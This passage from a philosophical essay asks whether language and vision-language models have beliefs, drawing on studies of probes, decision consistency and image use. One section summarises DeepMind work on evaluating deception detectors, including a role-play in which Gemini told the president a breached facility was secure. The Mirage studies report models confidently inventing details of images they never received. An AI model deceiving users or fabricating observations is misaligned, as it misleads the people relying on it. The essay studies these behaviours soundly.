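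A language model could in principle make the same inferences, which gives some support to the view that text can teach a lot about appearances. But Harnad's point applies here, because a blind adult has stroked a dog and knows what fur feels like. These results show how far words can extend experience, but not what words could do for someone who has none.

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Xu et al., *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) compares several language models' ratings of about 4,400 words with existing human ratings from two surveys, which had 829 and about 3,500 participants. Both people and models rated, for instance, how pleasant a thing is, how much they experience it by smell or sight, and how much they use their hands or feet with it.

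The models' ratings were most like people's on features that don't involve the senses or movement, such as how pleasant something is. They were less similar on sensory features and least similar on movement features. So text alone seems to fall short roughly where we would expect it to. Models that had also learned from images came closer to people on ratings related to vision.

These ratings measure how closely a model's idea of a flower resembles ours, not whether it has an idea of a flower at all. Someone with no sense of smell would also give unusual ratings for roses, but he could still think about roses and believe that there are some in the garden. The study is better evidence that a text-only model's concepts are incomplete than that they are about nothing.

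### From content to belief

Even if some of a text-only model's states are about apples and boxes, it doesn't follow that the model believes anything about them. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a system can have states with content and still not have a mind. A reader of their post, Wojciech Kryszak, objected that engineers also tune the settings of simple industrial controllers so that they guide successful behaviour. If that is enough for content, then even these controllers' settings have content, and a theory of belief has to require something more.

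Believing something requires taking it to be so, not only representing it as so. Someone who reads *The Lord of the Rings* represents Frodo as returning to the Shire but doesn't believe that anyone did. A model that keeps track of where the apple is in a story may be in a similar position. Shanahan's examples illustrate the difference well, even for readers who reject his claim that the model only predicts words. To have a belief about the apple, the model would need to treat "the apple is on the left" differently when it is true than when it is part of a story, and to stop treating it as true on learning otherwise.

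Some of this could show up in text. A model can change its answer when a user says that someone has moved the apple, and it can keep the plot of a novel apart from its answers about history. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue that behaviour like this gives us some reason to attribute beliefs to chatbots, unless other facts count against it. They regard belief as fairly undemanding compared with conscious experience. Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that models represent the world, but that beliefs also require stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for those inconclusive.

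Contact with the world would help with some of these questions. A camera pointed at the boxes would make it much clearer which apple the model's states are about, and the model could discover that a user had lied about the apple. Shanahan's comparison with the encyclopedia would also be less apt, because an encyclopedia doesn't change when the facts do. But the camera wouldn't turn a representation into a belief, since a supermarket self-checkout is in constant contact with the shopping and has no beliefs about it.

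Having states about the world doesn't seem to depend on action either. A system can get information through a camera or from other people's writing without acting. If action matters, it matters for how the system uses the information afterwards. A chimpanzee that thinks the apple is on the left can reach for it when hungry, whereas a text-only model can use the same information only to write.

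## Whether producing text already counts as acting

The argument that text-only models lack beliefs assumes that they don't act, because they only write. But writing is often a way of acting. When a woman tells a hungry visitor that the food is in the left box, she is acting, and her reason is that she wants him to eat and believes the food is there. If a chatbot's answer is an act in the same sense, the assumption is false.

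A printer or a man talking in his sleep can produce sentences without acting. The woman's answer is an act because she has a belief and a want that explain it. Similarly, a rat's lever press passes the devaluation test only if it depends on the rat's wanting the pellet. So anyone who says that a chatbot acts when it answers has already assumed that it has beliefs and wants. A fairer method is to test whether attributing beliefs and wants to a chatbot helps us predict its outputs across many cases.

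### A player with one want

The philosopher Keith Frankish uses this method in *What are large language models doing?* (2024), where he deliberately chooses the kind of theory most favourable to chatbots. On such a theory, whether a system has a belief depends on how the whole system tends to respond, not on what goes on inside it. He follows Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. We can work from physics, from what the thing's makers designed it to do, or from the beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its senses, needs and history. In the third method, which Dennett called the intentional stance, we treat the thing as having those beliefs and desires and predict that it will act rationally on them. For instance, we predict that a thirsty animal that can see a pool will go to it.

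Dennett held that a system really has the beliefs this method attributes to it if the method reliably predicts much of the system's behaviour and we can't feasibly get the same predictions another way. He added that we shouldn't attribute more detailed beliefs than the predictions need. A thermostat might count as believing that something is too something, but not that the room is too hot, since it can't tell rooms from anything else.

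Frankish tried this on ChatGPT, which was running GPT-3.5. He asked where the novelist Honoré de Balzac was married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. He then asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, where the bride was, and where Sally, whose favourite author is Balzac, should go to see the town where he married. All the answers fitted Berdychiv. If we knew only that ChatGPT was designed to hold conversations, we could predict that it would say something appropriate, but not what. To predict what it would say, we have to suppose it believes that Balzac married in Berdychiv and knows that people attend their own weddings. In another trial, it said that he married in Paris. Frankish acknowledges such errors but thinks that chatbots have millions of beliefs by this standard.

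Beliefs alone don't explain why anyone speaks. People say things because they want to inform, warn or persuade someone, and Frankish sees no reason to attribute such desires to a chatbot. We should attribute to a system the desires it ought to have given its needs, and a chatbot has no needs. It doesn't have to feed itself, reproduce or keep on good terms with anybody. Without desires, it is unclear why a chatbot says anything.

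Frankish models his solution on chess computers. We can predict a chess computer's moves by supposing that it wants to play chess, without supposing that it enjoys the game or wants to pass the time. He proposes that a chatbot likewise wants to play what he calls the chat game. The player receives text from an unknown source and has to reply as a cooperative human speaker would, by being informative, truthful, relevant and clear. On his account, when ChatGPT said that Balzac married in Berdychiv, it did so because it wanted to play this game and believed that the statement was a good move. It believed the statement was a good move because it believed that Balzac married there.

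He thinks chatbots act for reasons but perform only one kind of intentional action, making moves in the chat game. They don't advise, warn or apologise, though users may think they do. He calls them "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt" because they have plenty of beliefs and almost no desires. He compares the chat game to Sellars's language games without the steps from perception into language or from language to action.

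Frankish admits that treating people as only playing the chat game, as chatbots do, might predict their conversation just as well if conversation were all they did. But people also fetch water, catch trains and lock doors, and much of this is connected with what they say, so we need to attribute many more desires to make sense of it. The man with ALS who asked for soup one letter at a time seems to be a problem for this argument, since spelling was almost all he could do. But he had a body with needs, and by Dennett's rule we should attribute the corresponding desires to him. On this account, his needs separate him from a chatbot, and movement matters much less.

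It is harder to see how wanting to help someone differs from wanting to play a game whose rules require helpful replies. Frankish attributes desires by how well they predict behavior, so the two desires should lead to different predictions. He can answer that the game is the simpler explanation. But its rules would have to cover much of what we expect from someone who wants to help. A cooperative speaker warns people of dangers and comforts them when they are upset, so a good player would too. Someone could also argue that training gives a model something like needs, as evolution gave animals theirs. Frankish calls his view a default position that strong arguments could overturn, which seems about right. His argument shows that we can make sense of a chatbot's text with very few desires, but not that the chatbot has no others.

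Critics may also say that ChatGPT has beliefs only about which sentences to produce, not about Balzac. Frankish suspects that this description would predict the same outputs as one that attributes beliefs about Balzac, and for him that means both state the same facts. A representationalist would disagree, because the descriptions differ on what the model's internal states represent. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument about bats also depended on what internal states represent.

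### Basic beliefs and superbeliefs

Frankish also thinks the word "belief" covers two states. One is basic belief, which we share with other animals and which doesn't involve language. Having a basic belief is just being disposed to respond as if something were so. The chimpanzee's belief that the apple is in the left box is an example.

The second kind, which he calls "superbelief", needs language and is probably unique to humans. Someone who has a superbelief has committed herself to using a claim as a premise in conscious reasoning. For example, a shopper may accept that she should avoid monosodium glutamate. She then reads that a brand of crackers contains it, concludes that she should avoid those crackers and doesn't buy them. Her superbelief depends on a basic belief that she has made this commitment.

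Dennett had earlier described a similar attitude, in which people take a sentence to be true, sometimes without understanding it very well. His example was "Balzac was married in Berdychiv", which a character in Chekhov's *Three Sisters* reads aloud from a newspaper. Dennett never forgot the sentence and would have bet on it in a quiz, but it played no other part in his life. Frankish chose his test question for this reason. He thinks a chatbot's beliefs are rather like Dennett's opinion about Balzac, since they guide only what it says and it can have them without much understanding.

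People also put such sentences to use, as the shopper did. According to Frankish, they can do this only because abilities that don't depend on language help them decide which premises to accept, which goals to pursue and whether to act on a conclusion. He compares a chatbot to a penthouse without the floors below, because it has the tools for explicit reasoning but not these other abilities.

If he is right, Davidson's claim that belief requires language is partly true, because one kind of belief does require it. But that kind depends on a more basic kind that doesn't, and a chimpanzee has only the basic kind.

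By his own test, however, ChatGPT's belief about Balzac is a basic belief, because he attributes it based on predictable responses. Yet he also says that chatbots lack the basic abilities we share with animals. The two claims are consistent if very different causes can produce the same pattern of responses. But then a chatbot's basic beliefs have much less in common with a chimpanzee's than the shared name suggests, because they only help it continue a conversation and don't help it get what it needs, as a chimpanzee's do.

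### Steady answers

Schwitzgebel also judges models by their outward behavior, but without considering what they want. For people, his dispositional theory counts a believer's tendencies to act, to draw conclusions and to have experiences such as surprise at an empty fridge.

For language models he leaves out the experiences and writes "belief*", with an asterisk, to mark the difference. A model believes* something if it meets these conditions:

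- It consistently says so when someone asks.
- It often says so when the matter is relevant to something else it is writing.
- It rarely denies it or claims not to know.
- It usually draws the obvious conclusions when they matter to what it is writing.

Schwitzgebel thought GPT-4 didn't believe* that cobalt, or any other element, is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. But perhaps it did believe* that Paris is the capital of France. When he suggested that the capital was Nice, it contradicted him, and it used the fact about Paris to recommend places to a tourist who wanted to avoid the capital.

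This test counts producing text as behaviour whether or not the model does it for a reason, so it is easier to apply than Frankish's. But a model that passes has met only part of Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief in people. He expects people to drop the asterisk because it is convenient to talk about what models think. He may be right about how people will use the word, but that doesn't show that belief and belief* are the same.

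This test depends heavily on how stable a model's answers are, and Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. A slight change in how someone asks a question can produce a very different answer. They consider two replies. One is that every conversation creates a new agent, so a session about chess contains an agent that wants to win and a session about poetry contains one with no interest in chess. The other is that the model has a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and is lying in at least one of its answers when it contradicts itself.

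The second reply needs some limit, because if any awkward answer can count as a lie, no answer could be evidence that the model lacks a belief. The first reply is more promising, but it implies that the beliefs are short-lived, and it is unclear how much of what the model learned in training would count as anyone's beliefs between conversations.

To support their claim that text gives a model enough to do, Goldstein and Levinstein cite research by Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues in which models played games about cooperation. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide some money, and neither player gets anything unless the responder accepts. ChatGPT-3 tended to offer more if it had already played the responder. ChatGPT-4's offers didn't change, but it tended to ask for less as the responder if it had already played the proposer.

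They take this as a sign that models can plan around other agents. But the earlier round may have influenced the later one only because it was in the text the model was continuing. We could test this by inserting a round the model never played and checking whether its offers change in the same way. Goldstein and Levinstein call the evidence from games suggestive but "not decisive". They think the question is easier for representationalists than for interpretationists, because researchers can examine everything that happens inside a model.

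### What to look for inside a model

Ramsey measured belief by what people would risk. In a simple version, someone chooses between a dollar if one claim is true and a dollar if another is, and her choice shows which she thinks is more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that this doesn't work for language models, which can't receive the dollar and may not want it. They doubt that anyone could find stable beliefs in a model from its behaviour alone, and propose looking for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. They set four conditions for counting such a state as a belief, each of which it can meet to different degrees.

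| Condition | What the state has to do | What makes it hard to establish |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | Be mostly right about things the model should know | A probe may detect something else that goes with truth in the examples, such as what is easy to check online |
| **Coherence** | Respect logic, and stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence | Other properties, such as what most Westerners believe, can be about as coherent as truth |
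| **Uniformity** | Mark truth in the same way whatever the subject | Max Tegmark and Samuel Marks found signs that models mark it differently even for closely related kinds of sentence |
| **Use** | Help determine what the model writes, in the way a belief would | Nobody knows in general how a model gets from its internal states to its text |

The first condition alone is not enough. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell from a model's internal activity whether a sentence was true, and the probes did very well. But the sentences included no negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after some training on other negated sentences, so the probes had not been detecting truth.

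A coherent model that puts the cup to the right of the dog should also put the dog to the left of the cup. Researchers can check this without knowing where the cup is, but there are many ways to be coherent and still wrong, just as a novel can be consistent about events that never happened.

Of the conditions for belief, use is the closest to action. Suppose a model's state for "umbrellas keep people dry" marks the sentence as true, and someone asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. The model recommends the umbrella. If researchers alter the state so that it marks the sentence as false, and the model then recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it was using the state as a belief. The model's advice depends on what it takes umbrellas to do, even though giving that advice requires no physical movement.

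This condition is weaker than requiring the model to act for a reason, because Herrmann and Levinstein don't require it to have desires. But they admit that use is hard to test without knowing a model's aims. A model that wants to tell the truth and one that wants to deceive would both do better with true beliefs, but they would write quite different things. This doesn't matter much in the umbrella example, because the question makes it clear what good advice would be.

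Uniformity is the least convincing of the four conditions on belief. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that it is partly practical, because researchers can't do much with a state they have to find again for each subject. But whether a creature has beliefs doesn't depend on how easy they are to study. Herrmann and Levinstein grant that a model that tracked truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense, though no single state that represented truth. They don't claim that any model meets all four conditions, and they think that attributing beliefs to models would be much less helpful if none does.

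### When nobody knows what the model wants

Researchers at Google DeepMind ran into the same difficulty while studying deception. To test whether a detector can catch an AI system deceiving people, they need examples where they are sure the system is deceptive and others where they are sure it is honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody has enough of these examples, because it is hard to tell what a model believes and wants.

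Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad. If we know two of them, we can often predict the third, though several sets of beliefs may fit the same behaviour. Bennett made much the same point about animals, but the ambiguity causes less trouble for them because we can usually assume that they want to eat, flee, fight or mate. Researchers don't know what drives to assume for a language model, or whether it has any. We could say that it wants to make fewer errors in its training task, but Smith and colleagues compare this to saying that animals want to maximise their genetic fitness, which animals don't think about.

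In ordinary conversation, a language model's only actions are the things it says. With people, the most convincing evidence of deception is an action that contradicts their words. If a man tells his neighbour that the ice on a lake is safe and then walks the long way round, we can tell that he doesn't believe it. If a chatbot says that the ice is safe and then says that it isn't, we have nothing else to tell us which statement it believes.

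Smith and colleagues found that telling a model it is someone or something else can have different effects. In one test, designed by other researchers to measure honesty, the model is told that it is a secret service agent guarding a facility that has had a security breach nobody else knows about. The US president then asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that it was, but it also described its rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in such tests that it could stop role-playing, it almost always went back to describing itself as Gemini. But when they told it that it was Qwen, a rival model, it was very hard to get it to admit that it wasn't, and they suspect that its belief about what it was had really changed.

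A false statement could therefore be a lie, a piece of fiction or an honest mistake, and the words alone may not show which. Frankish's proposal doesn't help, because if the model wants only to play the chat game, a good story is as good a move as the truth when the user seems to want a story. We would learn what the model considers an appropriate reply, which may differ from what it takes to be true.

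The researchers' own evidence suggests that conversation can be informative, since they distinguished the two cases by asking further questions. They think questioning is often enough to find out whether a model believes something, as long as it answers consistently when they rephrase the question. It stops being reliable when the model may be keeping up a lie. Their objection is therefore strongest for the cases they care about most, and weaker for a question about Balzac, where nobody has particular reason to suspect deceit. The objection also concerns only the evidence, since a model may have beliefs even if they are hard to detect because it only talks.

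### Putting the motive into the question

Smolin and Wilder avoid part of this problem by telling the model what counts as a good outcome. They gave it three tasks, with 500 cases of each. In the first, the model read a short profile of a real patient from a US health survey and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. The second used Werewolf, a party game in which most players try to work out which of the others are secretly werewolves. The model read what one innocent player knew at some point in a game and judged whether another player was a werewolf. In the third, it read a description of a social science experiment and predicted which of two groups would have the higher average result.

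Each of the nine models answered 16 questions about every case. Three of the questions asked how likely something was. For a kidney patient, the model gave a probability, rated it on a scale from very unlikely to very likely, and picked the range that contained it. The other 13 questions asked for a decision. One asked only whether to screen the patient. Four gave a cut-off for screening, such as a probability of disease of at least 20 per cent. Four offered a bet, and four stated how much worse it is to miss a sick patient than to screen a healthy one.

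These last three groups match one another. Suppose a bet wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not. If the probability of disease is *p*, the bet is worth 4*p* − (1 − *p*) points on average, which is more than zero when *p* is above 20 per cent. If missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one, screening is also worthwhile above 20 per cent. So anyone who only wants the best average result should treat the bet, the comparison of errors and the 20 per cent cut-off alike.

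Smolin and Wilder write *z* for the single number that they infer for each case, the model's supposed degree of belief. It lies between 0 and 1, and they assume that it accounts for all 16 answers. The probability a model reports varies around *z*. For each decision, they use the formula

logit Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) = α + β · logit(*z*).

The left-hand side is the logit of the probability that the model takes the action, such as recommending screening, when its degree of belief is *z*. The logit of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which is zero at 50 per cent, negative below it and positive above it. The researchers estimate α and β separately for each question from a set of training cases. They require β to be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes the action more likely.

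Here is an invented example. Suppose that for one model and the plain screening question, α is 2.8 and β is 2.

1. For a patient with *z* = 0.1, logit(*z*) is about −2.2. The right-hand side is 2.8 − 4.4 = −1.6, which means that the model recommends screening about 17 per cent of the time.
2. For a patient with *z* = 0.3, logit(*z*) is about −0.85. The right-hand side is 2.8 − 1.7 = 1.1, and the model recommends screening about 75 per cent of the time.
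3. The model is equally likely to recommend screening or not when the right-hand side is zero. This happens when logit(*z*) = −α/β = −1.4, so *z* is about 0.2.

This model behaves as though it had a cut-off of about 20 per cent but applied it inconsistently. If α were 11.2 and β were 8, the cut-off would be the same, but the model would recommend screening the first patient about 0.2 per cent of the time and the second about 99 per cent of the time. The stronger models in the study came closer to this pattern.

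Smolin and Wilder tested the formula on cases they hadn't used for the estimates. They predicted the 13 decisions from the three answers about likelihood, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of answers in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time (the concordance index) and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers (R²). Weaker models did much worse on both measures.

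In a harder test, the researchers used the formula to predict kinds of decisions it had not been fitted to. They estimated a shared version from two of the three groups of matched questions, or from two of the three kinds of case, and applied it to the third. Predictions for the most capable models remained accurate, with an R² of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision worded differently, while the strongest models showed little of this difference.

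This partly answers the complaint that a model doesn't care about money. The question tells the model which result to aim for, and its answers show whether it followed the instruction, so we don't have to suppose that it wants points. If the strongest models were only producing whatever sounded suitable, it would be surprising for their bets, cut-offs and stated probabilities to fit together so well. The experiment also shows that a decision expressed only in text can play the part of an act, because it can conflict with an estimate, as walking round the lake conflicts with saying that the ice is safe.

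But the resemblance is limited. The man avoids the ice because he doesn't want to drown. The model chooses as someone with the stated aim would, and it could do that while playing Frankish's game. A program that calculated kidney risk from a patient's age and weight, and compared the result with whatever cut-off it was given, would also pass the kidney part of the test perfectly, but few people would say it believed anything. An interpretationist can reply that no such program could also play Werewolf and predict the results of experiments. That is a good reply if what matters is how much of a system's behaviour we can predict by attributing beliefs to it.

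The prompts also asked the model to give its reasoning before it answered, so it could estimate a probability in writing and then apply the rule in the question to that estimate. To find out how much depends on this written reasoning, Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case five separate times without settling on a number, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. Typically about half of the variation in the answers about a case came from which piece of reasoning the model had written. Two runs of the same model can thus end up with different degrees of belief about the same patient, which lends some support to the suggestion that each conversation has beliefs of its own. It also means that a model can form an opinion as it writes, as well as report one it already has.

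Smolin and Wilder call their approach purely predictive, and say that a sceptic could accept all the results and still deny that they are evidence of belief. They also warn against assuming that models form beliefs as people do. Other researchers they cite have argued that what agents say they believe can differ from what they do, so consistency in answers to one-off questions may not carry over to longer tasks. In their experiment, each decision ended when the model answered. Nobody screened a patient on its advice, and it received no feedback on whether it was right.

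## Vision-language models: perception without movement

The models that judged kidney patients for Smolin and Wilder could not check the written profiles they were given. A vision-language model accepts images as well as text, so it can get information about a thing from a picture of it.

### How a picture gets into the model

Developers usually build a vision-language model by joining a language model to an image encoder, a neural network that turns pictures into numbers. Designs vary, but a photograph typically goes through these steps:

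1. Software resizes the photograph and cuts it into small squares called patches. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high gives 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches.
2. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. It adjusts each vector in light of the others, so the numbers for a patch of shiny red can come to reflect that it is part of an apple and not part of a car.
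3. Another small network converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for word tokens.
4. The language model processes patches and words together and predicts the next token, as it would for text alone.

The model learns to connect pictures and words from a huge number of images paired with text, such as captions. Shanahan explains that this training lets it predict how a text will continue, given an image. If the text so far is "The apple is in the", a well-trained model should rate "left" as more likely when the photograph shows the apple in the left box.

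Suppose a user writes that she has put the apple in the left box, and attaches a photograph of two open boxes with the apple in the right one. A text-only model would have only her sentence, so if she was mistaken, its answer about where the apple is would be wrong too. The photograph shows the apple on the right regardless of what she believes, because light from the apple produced the pixels. A model that uses the picture can correct her. In Sellars's terms, it has an entry into language from something other than language. Photographs may be old or edited, but eyesight can also mislead.

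### The argument for perceptual belief

Someone who thinks this is enough for belief can argue as follows. A person has a perceptual belief that the apple is on the right when the scene puts her, through her senses, in a state that represents the apple as being there, and she uses that state in her reasoning. The photograph puts the model into a state that depends on where the apple was. The model can use this state to say that the left box is empty, tell a hungry visitor where to look, or correct the user. A supermarket self-checkout can't do anything like this with the weight on its scale. The model doesn't move, but neither do the Weather Watchers, who seem to believe that rain is coming because they see clouds.

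The model learned to connect pictures with words from captions people wrote, so one objection is that it may only be repeating what people say about such pictures. But children also learn "apple" from people who already use the word. Captions even bring training a little closer to Davidson's triangle, since the caption's writer and the model both respond to the same picture, though the triangle is incomplete because the writer never responds to the model.

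Shanahan's kennel example is a better version of this objection. He thinks a model's words are only correlated with pictures, whereas our words are causally related to the world. He is right that training on image-text pairs doesn't determine which feature of a picture the model responds to. But if someone photographs a dog and the model outputs "dog", the dog helped cause the word. The model might have produced the word anyway because of a kennel in the picture, which we can test by removing the dog and leaving the kennel. So the objection applies to some models and pictures, not to vision-language models in general.

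The model also can't change its view. If the left box has a lid on, a person can lift it, while the model has only the pixels it was given. But people often form perceptual beliefs from views they can't control. Someone watching a recording of a football match believes that a player has scored, though she can't move the camera. A fixed view limits what a viewer can find out, but doesn't rule out learning something from it.

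### Answering without looking

A more serious worry is that a model given a picture may still answer from the words. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested this by writing 200 questions about images in 20 categories, such as what type of fracture is visible in a chest X-ray, and sending them with no image and no mention that one was missing. Each model they tried, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60 per cent of the time on average. When the researchers added the kind of instructions testers commonly use, most models did so 90 to 100 per cent of the time.

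The invented details included car number plates and expiry dates. The researchers call a description of an absent image a mirage. They also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without providing any images. Its diagnoses leaned heavily towards illness, and heart attacks and skin cancer were among the most common.

Next, they gave four models the questions from six widely used tests of visual understanding, with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept on average 70 to 80 per cent of their original accuracy. Guessing explains part of this, because one of the tests consists of yes-or-no questions, and random guessing gets about half of those right. But they also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On questions that weren't in its training data, it outperformed every large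 vision-language model in the comparison, and radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. So the wording of the questions must have contained many clues to the answers.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) suggests why training might produce this behaviour. The language part of the model has learned so much from text that it can often answer without the picture, which leaves the vision part with little error to learn from. People also tend to ask about a picture because something notable is in it, so the question hints at the answer. The paper argues that a model can do almost as well in training by inferring the most likely picture from the question and answering about that, and that more data of the same kind won't correct this.

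By their own figures, 46 per cent of the questions across ten subjects were answered correctly without the image by at least one of five models. The benefit of having the image varied widely by subject, from about 1 percentage point of accuracy in one to 77 points in another.

It is harder to tell whether a model is ignoring a picture that it does have. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's response to a picture and a question with its response to the question alone, as an indirect sign of whether the model is using the picture. The sign can be wrong in an individual case, because a model, like a person, might say that a banana is yellow with or without a photograph and still use the photograph when it has one.

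Asadi and colleagues made a stricter test from three of the benchmarks by removing every question that any of GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without the image. About a quarter of each benchmark remained.

| Test | Questions left | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MMMU-Pro** (academic subjects) | 428 of 1,730 | 76% → 67% | 68% → 68% | 81% → 73% |
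| **MedXpertQA-MM** (medicine) | 514 of 2,000 | 66% → 41% | 66% → 39% | 78% → 52% |
| **MicroVQA** (microscope images) | 240 of 1,042 | 62% → 15% | 64% → 22% | 69% → 23% |

Each pair of percentages gives a model's accuracy with images on the full test and then on the remaining questions. Some of the drop in scores that Asadi and colleagues emphasise is inevitable, because they kept only questions that these models find hard to answer from text. The first row seems more informative. On questions that the words alone didn't help them answer, the models were right about 70 per cent of the time with the picture, which is very hard to explain unless they were using it. The last row suggests that they weren't using the microscope images, since each question had five possible answers and random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

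Another way to test a model is to keep the picture and change what happens in it. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) uses computer-generated films in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls along a path that either has a brick on it or doesn't, and the ball either changes course or carries straight on. Rolling straight on is normal without the brick and impossible with it, so a correct judgement has to take account of both the brick and the ball's path. People judged correctly whether a film was physically possible 96 per cent of the time. GPT-4o was right 54 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 56 per cent, against 50 per cent for guessing, even though the researchers counted only each model's best run. The models may have detected the brick and the ball but failed to combine the two, so the result doesn't show that they made no use of the film.

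All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The results suggest that a model's answers depend on the picture for some kinds of question but not for others. If the photograph leads a model to answer that the apple is in the left box, the model may have a perceptual belief, but if it would have given the same answer without the photograph, any belief it has isn't perceptual.

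The mirages also show that a model may fail to distinguish seeing from guessing. Jones and Call's chimpanzees did distinguish the two, since they were more willing to trade away a guess. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and that it should guess, its answers became less accurate on all three benchmarks where they tried this. They infer that the model works differently when it proceeds as if it had an image, though they didn't examine what happens inside it.

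### The kitten that was carried

Some researchers hold that perception itself depends on movement that the perceiver produces. If so, a vision-language model doesn't perceive anything, however well it uses pictures. The most famous evidence is Richard Held and Alan Hein's 1963 experiment on kittens, which *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) reviews along with Held's other work.

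Held and Hein raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs into a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten could walk, and its movements pulled round the other, which couldn't, so both had much the same changing view. They then tested the kittens on a "visual cliff", a glass surface that looks like a shallow step on one side and a deep drop on the other. The kittens that had walked treated the two sides differently, but the carried kittens showed no sign of doing so. Held and Hein concluded that self-produced movement is crucial for developing visual skills.

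A kitten that steps out over an apparent drop may not have seen the drop, or it may have seen it but not learned to use what it saw in walking. Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020), in *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, describe the second possibility, in which both kittens had the same visual experience but the carried one had not yet learned to connect it with commands to its muscles.

A follow-up experiment by Held's group fits the second possibility quite well. Each kitten used one eye while it walked and the other while it was carried. Later, it passed the cliff test with the first eye and failed with the second. The kittens could clearly walk and avoid drops, so their deficit was specific to one eye. The experiment doesn't show whether that eye gave them a poorer view of the drop or only failed to guide their legs. The tests in the series measured only what kittens did with their legs and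 paws. Measuring, for example, whether a carried kitten looked longer at something impossible might have revealed an expectation that its legs didn't use.

A dispositionalist could object that a state which doesn't make the kitten avoid the drop isn't a belief that there is a drop. The objection is reasonable for a kitten that wants to be safe and is free to walk away. But the kitten may lack the disposition to avoid the drop because it hasn't yet learned to control its legs by sight, just as a first-time skier may see a tree clearly and still ski into it.

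Other researchers had trouble repeating the original result. One team suspected that the carried kittens had paid less attention. They gave some kittens toy racing cars to watch and let others drive a small cart by lifting their heads to press a switch. Both groups could tell the deep side from the shallow side, though neither had walked. This counts against the idea that learning to see depth requires walking, but it doesn't rule out that some movement is needed. Froese and Ortiz-Garin point out that all the kittens could still move their heads and eyes.

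### Is moving part of perceiving?

The philosopher Alva Noë and the psychologist Kevin O'Regan defend the enactive view that perceiving is a skilled activity. On this view, seeing an apple involves a practical grasp of how its appearance would change if we walked round it, leaned closer or looked away. Enactivists use the term "sensorimotor contingencies" for these regular links between movement and sensation. Bermejo and colleagues suggest that the view's main rivals treat vision as the typical example of perception, while enactivists treat touch that way. For example, we find out how soft a sponge is by squeezing it.

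They distinguish three claims that are easy to confuse. Movement might make perceptual learning easier without being needed for it. It might be a necessary cause of the learning, as Held thought. Or it might be part of what perceiving or perceptual learning is, which is the strongest claim. The last two differ in the way that the cause of a belief differs from what the belief consists in. Even if every animal needs to move to learn to see, an animal that has learned might go on seeing while completely still.

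The psychologist James Gibson thought that moving matters to perception, but he rejected the two stronger claims. He thought a perceiver needs the pattern of change that movement produces, no matter who produces the movement. The psychologist Irving Rock also thought that moving helps only because it lets us pick up certain information. Held had found that people wearing prisms that shift everything sideways learned to compensate if they walked about, but not if someone pushed them in a wheelchair. Several later studies found no such difference, and some found that people could adapt without moving at all.

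Some evidence goes against the critics. In experiments by Mark Wexler, people who moved their own heads perceived the same ambiguous visual motion differently from people whom an experimenter moved. Bermejo and colleagues think both camps could explain this, because the brain's commands to the muscles might just be another source of information.

Froese and Ortiz-Garin tested whether controlling a movement helps people perceive, separately from the movement itself. In each of 35 pairs, two blindfolded people each held a device that vibrates according to how far away an object is. One person slid both devices past two objects, 5 and 8 centimetres wide, while the other person's hand was moved passively. Both then said which object was wider. If controlling the movement is part of perceiving, the person in control might be expected to do better, but the experiment found no evidence of this.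 The test was weak because several participants later said they had used strategies that didn't involve perceiving the objects in space.

Some versions of the enactive view also require very little movement. Bermejo and colleagues count shifting one's attention as activity, and give locked-in patients who learn to use a brain-computer interface as an example of activity that is hardly visible from outside. This makes the view more plausible but harder to use against language models. Many of these models have a component called "attention", which gives some parts of the input more weight than others. The shared name doesn't show that the two are alike, but an enactivist who relies on attention has to explain why the models' kind doesn't count.

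An enactivist could also accept that a vision-language model has beliefs and deny only that it sees. Someone who reads a thermometer through a window can believe that it is freezing outside without feeling the cold. Similarly, a photograph might inform the model about the apple without giving it anything like our experience of seeing one. So even the strongest enactive claim would count more against perception in these models than against belief.

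### Learning physics by watching

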